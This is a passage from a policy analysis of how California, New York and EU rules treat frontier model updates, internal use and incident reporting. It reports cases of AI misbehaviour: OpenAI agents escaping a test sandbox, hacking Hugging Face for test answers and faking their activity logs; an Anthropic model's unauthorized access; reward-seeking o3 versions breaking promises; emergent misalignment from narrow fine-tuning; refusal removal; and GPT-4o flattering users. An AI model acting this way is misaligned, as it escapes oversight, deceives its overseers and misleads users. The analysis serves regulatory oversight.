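This is only OpenAI's public summary for the EU, and the full version may follow the Code more closely. Even if it doesn't, OpenAI committed to the Code by signing it, and the AI Office can judge the company by the Code's terms. But California could enforce only the summary's weaker wording, because the same document serves as OpenAI's framework there.

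### Who decides, and who can check

The company is the first to judge whether a change is material, as it is in the states. GovAI finds that the existing requirements leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office, which makes their evaluations hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026) similarly argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies choose what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

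The Code already does part of this. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. If a company decides that a checkpoint is too minor for an updated report, the AI Office can ask to see the reasoning, but it would first have to suspect that the checkpoint mattered.

The Code also tries to separate the people who judge risk from those who want to release the model. A company can show that it has divided responsibilities properly by, among other things, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these provisions and includes a checklist for companies.

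Members of the public can't check the company's judgment, because they see at most a summary of an updated report.

Measure 7.6 binds only companies that have signed the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the other two, on transparency and copyright. Meta isn't listed as a signatory.

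Meta still has to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. That article's general duties, which CSET lists, don't include Model Reports or a six-month schedule, so a company that hasn't signed the Code can choose its own way to keep its assessments current. GovAI notes that the Code still informs how the Commission judges these alternatives. A company that never reassessed its models after release would find it hard to show that it complies.

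The difference also affects penalties. Because the Code is voluntary, missing an update does not in itself breach the AI Act. The omission weakens a signatory's claim to have met its legal duties by following the Code, but the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act to impose a penalty.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that companies whose models have systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These could help it discover updates that a company wrongly considered minor.

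The AI Office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that happened over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

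Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal incident report in another case, involving the software platform RubyGems. Euractiv noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

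For Model Reports, the threshold for a "serious" incident matters less, because near misses can also be grounds for an update. If a company had accepted the risk of losing control of its model because it assumed its test environment was secure, the model's escape from that environment would undermine the company's reasoning even if it caused little damage. Other companies with similar models and test environments might also have to reconsider their reports.

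In September, a spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). At a July meeting on parts of the Code, the AI Office explained to signatories how data on a model's use after release can support risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data could show that a Model Report needs updating when tests before release had not.

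The AI Office has few people to check companies' judgments about what is material. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit alone.

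## Internal use, previews and the meaning of "deploy"

In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. A company can therefore train a much more dangerous version and use it for months without publishing a report, as long as no outsider gets access. EU law uses a different term, "placing on the market", which can cover some internal use.

California and New York both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access that a developer gives mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, use the same wording.

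### Employees, contractors and affiliates

Neither law defines "third party", but a company's own employees clearly aren't third parties. If 5,000 of them use a new model every day to write code, and thousands of copies run unattended as research agents, the company hasn't deployed the model and doesn't need a transparency report for it, however capable the model is.

Contractors are harder to classify. A freelance engineer who works on the company's systems under its direction is much like an employee, so a court would probably treat the engineer's access as internal use. But an outside law firm that uses the model to draft the developer's contracts is a separate business and is neither developing nor evaluating the model, so its use counts as deployment if the definition is read literally. The developer could argue that the firm was only acting on the developer's behalf.

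Lawmakers did distinguish contractors from employees elsewhere in SB 53. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*. This is weak evidence about what "third party" means, though, because the two provisions have different purposes.

Affiliates are companies under common control, such as a parent and its subsidiary. Both laws define the word but use it only to add up revenue. Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model to all 50,000 employees of its parent company. The state could argue that the parent is a third party because it is a separate legal person. It could add that lawmakers had already defined "affiliate" and chose not to exempt affiliates. The developer could argue that "third party" normally means someone outside the corporate group.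 That argument is stronger in New York, where "person" can include a "group of persons acting in concert".

If the parent builds the model into a product for the public, the model is deployed on either reading. An investor that doesn't control the developer isn't an affiliate, so giving the investor's staff the model for their own work also counts as deployment.

A government agency is also a third party in the ordinary sense. Giving an agency an unreleased model for intelligence work would therefore require a transparency report, although the developer could make any redactions needed to protect national security.

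### Previews and outside evaluators

The definition of "deploy" has no minimum number of users, and the users don't have to pay. Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model to 50 software companies so they can fix flaws in their products before the general release. Those companies are using the model for their own work, so the developer has deployed it. The report is due by the time the first company gets access, even if all 50 have signed confidentiality agreements.

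If the developer releases the same model to everyone three months later, it probably doesn't need a second report, because the model is no longer new and nobody has modified it. But the risk may have changed a great deal, since millions of unvetted people can now use a model that was previously limited to 50 vetted companies. The EU Code treats a material change in a model's use as grounds for updating a Model Report. The state laws have no equivalent, though a company could promise such updates in its framework.

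The exception for evaluation covers outside testers such as METR. Without it, a developer would have to publish the report before outsiders could run the tests that the report is supposed to summarize.

The exception depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, and a preview often has more than one purpose. If 20 security firms spend two weeks on tasks the developer chose and then report their results, the purpose is evaluation. If 2,000 customers pay to use the model for their own programming and occasionally rate an answer, the purpose is ordinary use, even if the developer calls it a "research preview". In cases between these two, a court would probably look at who chose the tasks, who paid, and what the developer did with the feedback.

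The exception also covers only the development or evaluation of the shared model. If a university lab uses a developer's unreleased model to generate training data for a model of its own, the developer has probably deployed the unreleased model, even though everyone involved is doing research. A report would also be due if an evaluator kept its access after the tests and started using the model for consulting work.

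### Publishing what an unreleased model writes

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, Retraction Watch reported. It made the manuscripts available but didn't let readers query the model, so the publication wasn't deployment and didn't require a transparency report. The same reasoning applies to a company that sells an app whose code an unreleased model wrote.

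The answer is less clear if outsiders choose what goes into the model. Suppose a developer invites mathematicians to submit problems, and an employee types each one into the model and emails back the answer. The mathematicians never log in, but in practice they are using the model, so a court could reasonably decide that the developer has made it available "for use".

Publishing a model's output can also pose some of the same risks as the model itself. Competitors can train their own models on the output, and a design for a dangerous pathogen would be harmful even if the public had no access to the model that produced it. Neither risk brings publication within the definition of "deploy".

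### What the states require for internal use

Under the text in Counsel Stack, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

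The laws don't define "extensively". A model that ten researchers try for a week probably isn't in extensive use, and one that writes most of the company's code probably is. But ten researchers could direct 10,000 agents, so counting human users would be a poor test.

The framework is public, but it doesn't have to reveal which unreleased models the company is using or what they can do.

Information about particular models may reach the state through summaries of internal-use risk assessments, which are due every three months by default. In California, a large developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page repeats this wording from the statute. In New York, the company must request a different schedule, and DIGIT must agree to it.

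Suppose a company starts using a model internally on 5 January, assesses it on 20 January and sends its summaries at the end of each quarter. The state learns about the model on 31 March, after 85 days of use. If the company has chosen a six-month schedule in California, the state learns about it on 30 June, after 176 days. A newer model may have replaced it by then. Neither state requires a summary before internal use begins.

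The RAISE Act covers only models with some connection to New York, so the state may never hear about some internal models. A model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in San Francisco probably has no such connection. If employees in the company's New York office use it too, the act probably applies.

Neither state publishes the summaries. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made internal-use risk assessments public, but lawmakers replaced them with confidential summaries to reduce opposition to the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California exempts the summaries from its public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

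New York's DIGIT may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. From 2028, its annual report may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could publish general findings about internal use without revealing trade secrets. For California, the committee lists a power to share incident reports and whistleblower reports, but not these summaries.

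In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find such limits confusing because assessments of internal models may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security. A state agency often lacks the expertise or authority to act on what it learns. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

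### Whether "any assessment" obliges a company to make one

The state laws require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that made no assessment this quarter could say it has nothing to summarize.

The state could reply that a three-month schedule makes sense only if companies keep making assessments. Its better argument is that the company must describe in its framework how it assesses internal-use risk, and must then follow that framework. If the company promises there to assess every model before extensive internal use, skipping an assessment is a violation, and leaving the summary blank doesn't excuse it.

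But the company writes that promise itself and could commit to very little. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, which suggests a company might openly say it doesn't assess some of them. The enacted text gives less support for this reading, since a developer has to describe how it approaches "assessing and managing" internal-use risk. A framework that excluded such assessments altogether would probably not comply, and it would be even harder to defend under New York's stricter wording.

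The summary rule most likely doesn't itself require an assessment. The framework rule requires some approach to assessment, but the company decides how often and how thoroughly to assess. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only what its assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to do fewer of them or to do them less carefully.

Once an assessment exists, "any" would cover an unfavorable memo by the company's safety team as well as the official evaluation that senior managers approved. The company might argue that the memo covered the model's abilities, not catastrophic risk from internal use, but that would be hard to believe if the memo warned that the model could disable the company's monitoring.

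### Placing a model on the market in the EU

Under the AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. This includes selling access through an online service and offering a chatbot built on the model. A preview for 50 European companies would very likely count too, but a preview only for American companies would not, even though it would be deployment under state law.

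Internal use can also qualify. The act's introductory recitals exempt a model that a company uses only for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines treat internal use that fails either condition as placing the model on the market.

If a developer used an unreleased model to reject job applicants in Paris, the Commission would consider the model to be on the market because its use affects the applicants' rights. It would probably reach the same conclusion about an unreleased model that approves every transaction for a payment service, because the service depends on it. A model that only runs experiments for the developer's researchers would not be considered on the market.

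An unreleased model that writes most of a company's software is a difficult case because the recitals and guidelines don't specify what "essential" means. It could mean that the product can't run without the model, or only that the model does an important part of the work behind it. On the second reading, many internal coding models would already be on the EU market.

The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But signatories to the Code of Practice agree to run quick tests at chosen points during development, protect the model's weights, and continue developing or using the model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Model Report, however, isn't due until the model goes on the market.

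When the report arrives, it must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office can therefore learn about months of internal use after the fact. If the company never puts the model on the market, the AI Office may never receive a report on it.

Under the Commission's broad definition of a model, if a company trains a released model further and keeps the new version internal, the two are the same model, which is already on the market. The company then has to include the internal version in its continuing risk assessment. But for a deliberate change, the Code doesn't require the updated report until the company makes the change available on the market, so the AI Office still might not hear about the new version while only employees use it.

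### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with the usual filters off, in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents escaped from that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

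The intrusion involved more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported. Narayan said most of the agents were copies of the unreleased model, and Mission Local reported that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The incident was therefore largely the work of a model the public could not use.

The table below shows what OpenAI had to report about the unreleased model before the test, assuming OpenAI had given no outsider access to the model except to develop or evaluate it.

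| Rules | Required before the test | Who would have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| California, framework | A description of how OpenAI manages risks from internal use and secures unreleased weights | The public |
| California, transparency report | Nothing | Nobody |
| California, internal-use summary | A summary of any relevant assessment, if one was due by then | The Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Nothing, because the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody |
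| EU Code | Risk assessment and security measures during development, but no Model Report before the model went on the market | The AI Office, if it asked for the records |

A report for the release of GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't have had to describe the stronger model or this test.

Even the confidential summary might not have covered the test. The state laws define catastrophic risk as arising from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", listing development and use separately. OpenAI could argue that evaluating a model is part of developing it, not "internal use". The state could answer that the framework rule on internal use expressly includes models that get around oversight, a danger whenever agents are running. The state's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but OpenAI's argument has some support in the text.

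If New York's law had already been in force, OpenAI would have had to send DIGIT a summary on much the same terms. New York also requires a disclosure statement, but it wouldn't have added anything about the model. Neither state would have required a public report on the unreleased model.

California didn't require a report afterwards either. Its 15-day deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident". At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to undermine its controls. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

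In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the incident met all parts of this definition. The public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local later reported that investigators had found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to show. The state would still have to show that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest part.

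OpenAI limited what the investigators, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, could examine. They could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can produce more evidence than a voluntary investigation, but it is available only after something has gone wrong.

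### OpenAI's requests and the laws that followed

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026 it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It made two main requests:

- Developers should have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.
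- The law should require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

OpenAI wanted to define a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not a model that secretly sabotaged its own developer's safety research, which might be just as worrying.

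These changes would extend the law to unreleased models, but they wouldn't change the meaning of "deploy". A company could monitor an internal model closely, find no serious incidents and still have no duty to publish anything about its capabilities.

The request came ten days before the end of the legislative session, and no amendment along these lines appears to have become law in 2026. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing that OpenAI supported, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors and bars unregistered people from carrying out certain AI audits from 2029. Both laws cover who checks compliance, while other laws determine when a developer must report.

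Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that most of the session's other AI bills concerned subjects such as employment, healthcare, advertising and chatbots. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that legislators questioned AI executives at an October hearing and called for broader safeguards. The state's November recommendation for independent testing throughout training is closer to OpenAI's request, but the Legislature would have to act on it.

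### The case for public reports on internal models

A developer's internal models are often its most capable, and it may run them with fewer safeguards than its products. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow if companies hold back dangerous abilities and use AI to speed up their own research. Reports triggered by deployment would then describe a shrinking share of what the companies' models can do.

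Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might cause an intelligence explosion. All of this could happen inside a company without any outsider having access to the model, so the most dangerous period might pass before the company owed its first transparency report.

Confidential summaries help only if officials receive them, understand them and can act on them. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". People outside the government can't check whether a company assessed its internal models, or how well. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, many of them at rival companies or universities, quickly raised important questions about the Hugging Face attack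 once the facts were public.

Companies have good reasons to object to publication. A detailed report on an unreleased model would reveal to competitors what was coming and how well a new method worked. Redactions could protect some of this information, but sometimes the company wants to keep the model's existence secret. This objection is strongest while the model is new and much weaker once the company has used it for a year or released something better.

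Security is a more serious concern. A report that described a model's hacking abilities and the gaps in the company's monitoring could help thieves decide what to steal and how. The models that would need the most secrecy are the most capable ones, which the public also has the strongest reason to know about. A company could describe a weakness only after fixing it, or give the technical details only to the government.

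Writing the reports would also take time. A company that started using a new checkpoint every week would need 52 reports a year if each checkpoint required its own. A single report covering a longer period would take much less time, and Arnold and Llerena think it would also reduce the pressure to rush assessments before a release.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its stronger security for training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. But most of that cost comes from protecting models, and describing the protections should cost far less. Darren Kimura, an executive interviewed for the article, warned that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb such costs. A reporting rule could avoid much of that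 problem by covering only companies with over $500 million in revenue, as the summary rule already does.

These objections are persuasive against publishing a full system card for every internal model as soon as employees start using it. They are much less persuasive against a short, delayed statement in which the company discloses that it has been using a model more capable than any it sells, and explains which risks it assessed and whether outsiders took part. Large developers must already summarize their internal-use assessments for the state, so the main extra work would be deciding what to remove before publication.

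## How much an update can change a model's risks

California, New York and the EU all let developers skip a report when an update changes little. That works only if developers can tell which updates change little. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some small changes made a model far more capable or far less trustworthy, while some expensive ones had almost no effect.

### More reinforcement learning on the same base

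The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had been through only its first large training run and trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The model's score on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

The reinforcement learning took less than 4 percent as many chip-hours as the full training of DeepSeek-V3, which shares the same base. It ran on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours, according to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, a figure that *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes from DeepSeek's own paper.

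The first round of reinforcement learning probably has the largest effect, and most models on sale have already had a lot of reinforcement learning. The last training stage of DeepSeek's R1 raised its score on AIME, a mathematics test, only from 78.1 to 79.8 percent and left its general knowledge score at about 91 percent. But R1's programming contest rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. If DeepSeek had retested only mathematics and general knowledge, it would have concluded that the last stage changed very little.

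The effects of a single run can be just as uneven in a much smaller model. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a cybersecurity model's scores by 36.1 and 45.1 points on two tests that require combining facts from several sources, but by only 5.8 and 9.7 points on two security tests. It also lowered the model's score on a programming test by 2.4 points.

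Reinforcement learning can also change what a model tends to do. A grader, usually software, scores each attempt, and the model may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards instead of what the developer wants. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these aims when both lead to the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run.

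Two copies of each version were fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task.

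The early version of o3 broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so further training widened the gap between the two conditions from 16 points to 78.

The researchers also used documents to teach four versions of o3 that the grader preferred a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions followed the grader's preference more. The trend was strong on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. When the documents instead said that users and OpenAI's leaders had opposite preferences, the gap between how much the models followed each changed comparatively little across versions, so the growing sensitivity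 was specific to the grader.

This run left out safety training, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that customers used. But they show that a report on an early checkpoint can be wrong about a later one in a way that's easy to miss. An honesty test could even make the later version look better, because it broke its promise only 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

Developers can predict some of these shifts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model's behavior before reinforcement learning is a useful guide to its behavior afterwards, but the frequency of a behavior can change dramatically. The report borrows an idea from population genetics to estimate the boost that each batch of training gives a behavior:

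boost = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of the model's attempts that show the behavior, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant for the training setup. For the same Ā, a behavior found in 1 percent of attempts gets a tenth of the boost that one found in 10 percent gets. It could therefore stay rare through several updates and then spread quickly.

Training can make a behavior more common even if the developer doesn't reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a toy model that reinforcement learning also strengthens traits that merely tend to accompany high-scoring answers.

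### Narrow fine-tuning

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. It wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave harmful or illegal advice in reply to harmless questions. On selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

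Copies trained on secure code didn't behave this way. Neither did copies trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, so the researchers suspect the apparent intent behind the examples matters. The fine-tuned model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer that retested only its refusals could have missed the change.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, after scoring more than a million answers. They also note that Betley's team picked its original eight questions partly because the answers were interesting. The rate was 20 percent on those eight questions and 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

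Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can usually avoid the problem. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping early could prevent it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. Results from a single model with 32 billion weights had led Betley and colleagues to doubt that stopping early would work. The newer study has better evidence on this point because it covers many more models. But both of the consistently affected open-weight models had more than 200 billion weights, so the low overall rate is less reassuring for frontier models.

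Few developers would deliberately train a product on sabotaged code. They are more likely to use reinforcement learning in which a model learns to cheat on its tests, which other researchers have found can cause the same broad misbehavior. Nasty chat answers still fall far short of the state laws' threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The results matter more under the EU Code, which counts a material change in a model's propensities as grounds for an updated report.

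### More thinking time and better tools

A developer can also improve a model's results without changing its weights. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed tools, prompting methods and other enhancements, and estimated that most of them helped as much as increasing training compute at least fivefold. Those estimates came from much weaker models than today's. Newer experiments show large gains on some tasks and almost none on others.

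*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They raised each task's token limit, let models summarize earlier work when the context window filled up, and allowed more than one answer. The table shows the average gain for six OpenAI and Anthropic models when the token limit rose from the top of its usual range.

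| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
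| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Raising the limit more than 600-fold hardly helped on HealthBench, while a tenfold increase helped a lot on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

In 71 hacking exercises, a model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens per exercise. The models learned whether each attempt had succeeded, which makes the task easier, but a real attacker often knows that too. A safety report that gives only a score at a low token limit may greatly understate what a customer could do with a higher one.

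Other studies of hacking found less consistent gains. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token limit made a negligible difference for one model on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, but not reliably on a benchmark of defensive security work.

The value of a tool also depends on the task. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to use a web browser for biology and hacking. The browser accounted for much of the improvement in biology. On the hacking exercises, the model made no attempt to browse 74 percent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 percent of the time. Because the team also changed the model's weights, this isn't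 a pure test of adding a tool.

### Changed safeguards

Much of the remaining improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, while the model did about as well as before on a general science test.

On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the anti-refusal and biology training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent. The released model could probably have answered many of these questions, but ordinary users couldn't easily get the answers.

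Whether a looser safeguard makes a report wrong therefore depends on what the developer tested. Any results for a version without refusals are still correct after the change, but a claim that the model won't help users build a weapon is now false. These experiments changed refusals inside the weights, but a looser external filter can have the same effect.

The same study provides some of the best evidence that a determined effort can change little. The team tried to make gpt-oss as good at hacking as possible, using OpenAI's own training methods and assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. It still couldn't break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses,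 such as poor time management, which earlier training was meant to fix.

Making a model safer can also affect its abilities. *RAISED* (2026) describes training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Extending one such method from 313 to 625 training steps made a model harder to hijack but lowered its scores on several unrelated tests. The size of this side effect varied between models.

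### Telling a real change from noise

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 test tasks before an update and 64 afterwards. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error, a measure of how far a score typically falls from its true value, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 points

The second score has a similar error, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. Even if the update had changed nothing, the second score would be at least 4 points higher about 30 percent of the time. The true change could plausibly be anything from a 10-point loss to an 18-point gain. The developer would need about 2,300 tasks for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 4-point gain at the usual level of statistical significance.

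Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the noise, but a model can still succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their AI programming agents ten times on the same 500 tasks without changing anything. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. According to the summary of their work in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of all 500 tasks, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. In another set of agent tests, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54 percent of the variation in scores to differences between identical runs.

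Small tests can also leave a large change in doubt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had completed it in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). If the two were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead by chance almost one time in five. The newer checkpoint probably was better, because it also solved a second network, which no model had done before. But a developer that had run only the first test could truthfully have reported no statistically significant improvement.

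### What this means for tests based on compute, capability and time

A test based on added training compute would probably have missed both DeepSeek's gains in mathematics and the misbehavior that followed fine-tuning on 6,000 examples. It could also require a report after a large training run that barely changed the model's abilities.

Capability tests are closer to what a safety report is about, but a developer would need to test both versions at the same token limits, including the highest that customers can use. If it tested the old version with 1 million tokens per task and the new one with 10 million, it couldn't tell how much of any gain came from training. It would also need enough tasks to detect a change that matters. Changes in safeguards, or in a model's tendency to please its grader, need separate tests.

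Elapsed time is a crude substitute for measuring how much a model has changed. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is about 2.4-fold growth every six months. But that trend is across successive leading models, and a model doesn't improve if its developer leaves it alone. A fixed date for the next report still helps when tests are noisy, because a small or badly chosen test can't postpone it.

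## Real updates tested against the three sets of rules

California's reporting duty covers releases since 1 January 2026, New York's starts a year later, and the EU gives providers of older models until August 2027 to comply. Several of the best-documented updates date from 2025, so they can only illustrate how the rules would work. The 2026 cases are also hypothetical under New York's law, but its wording is so close to California's that the two laws would almost always give the same result.

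### GPT-4o, April 2025: a nearly silent checkpoint

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI switched ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-4o, its main model at the time, without changing the model's name. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, agreed with bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. None of the three sets of duties applied yet.

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it published only a short release note. After the withdrawal, it explained that the update had combined several changes to post-training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update.

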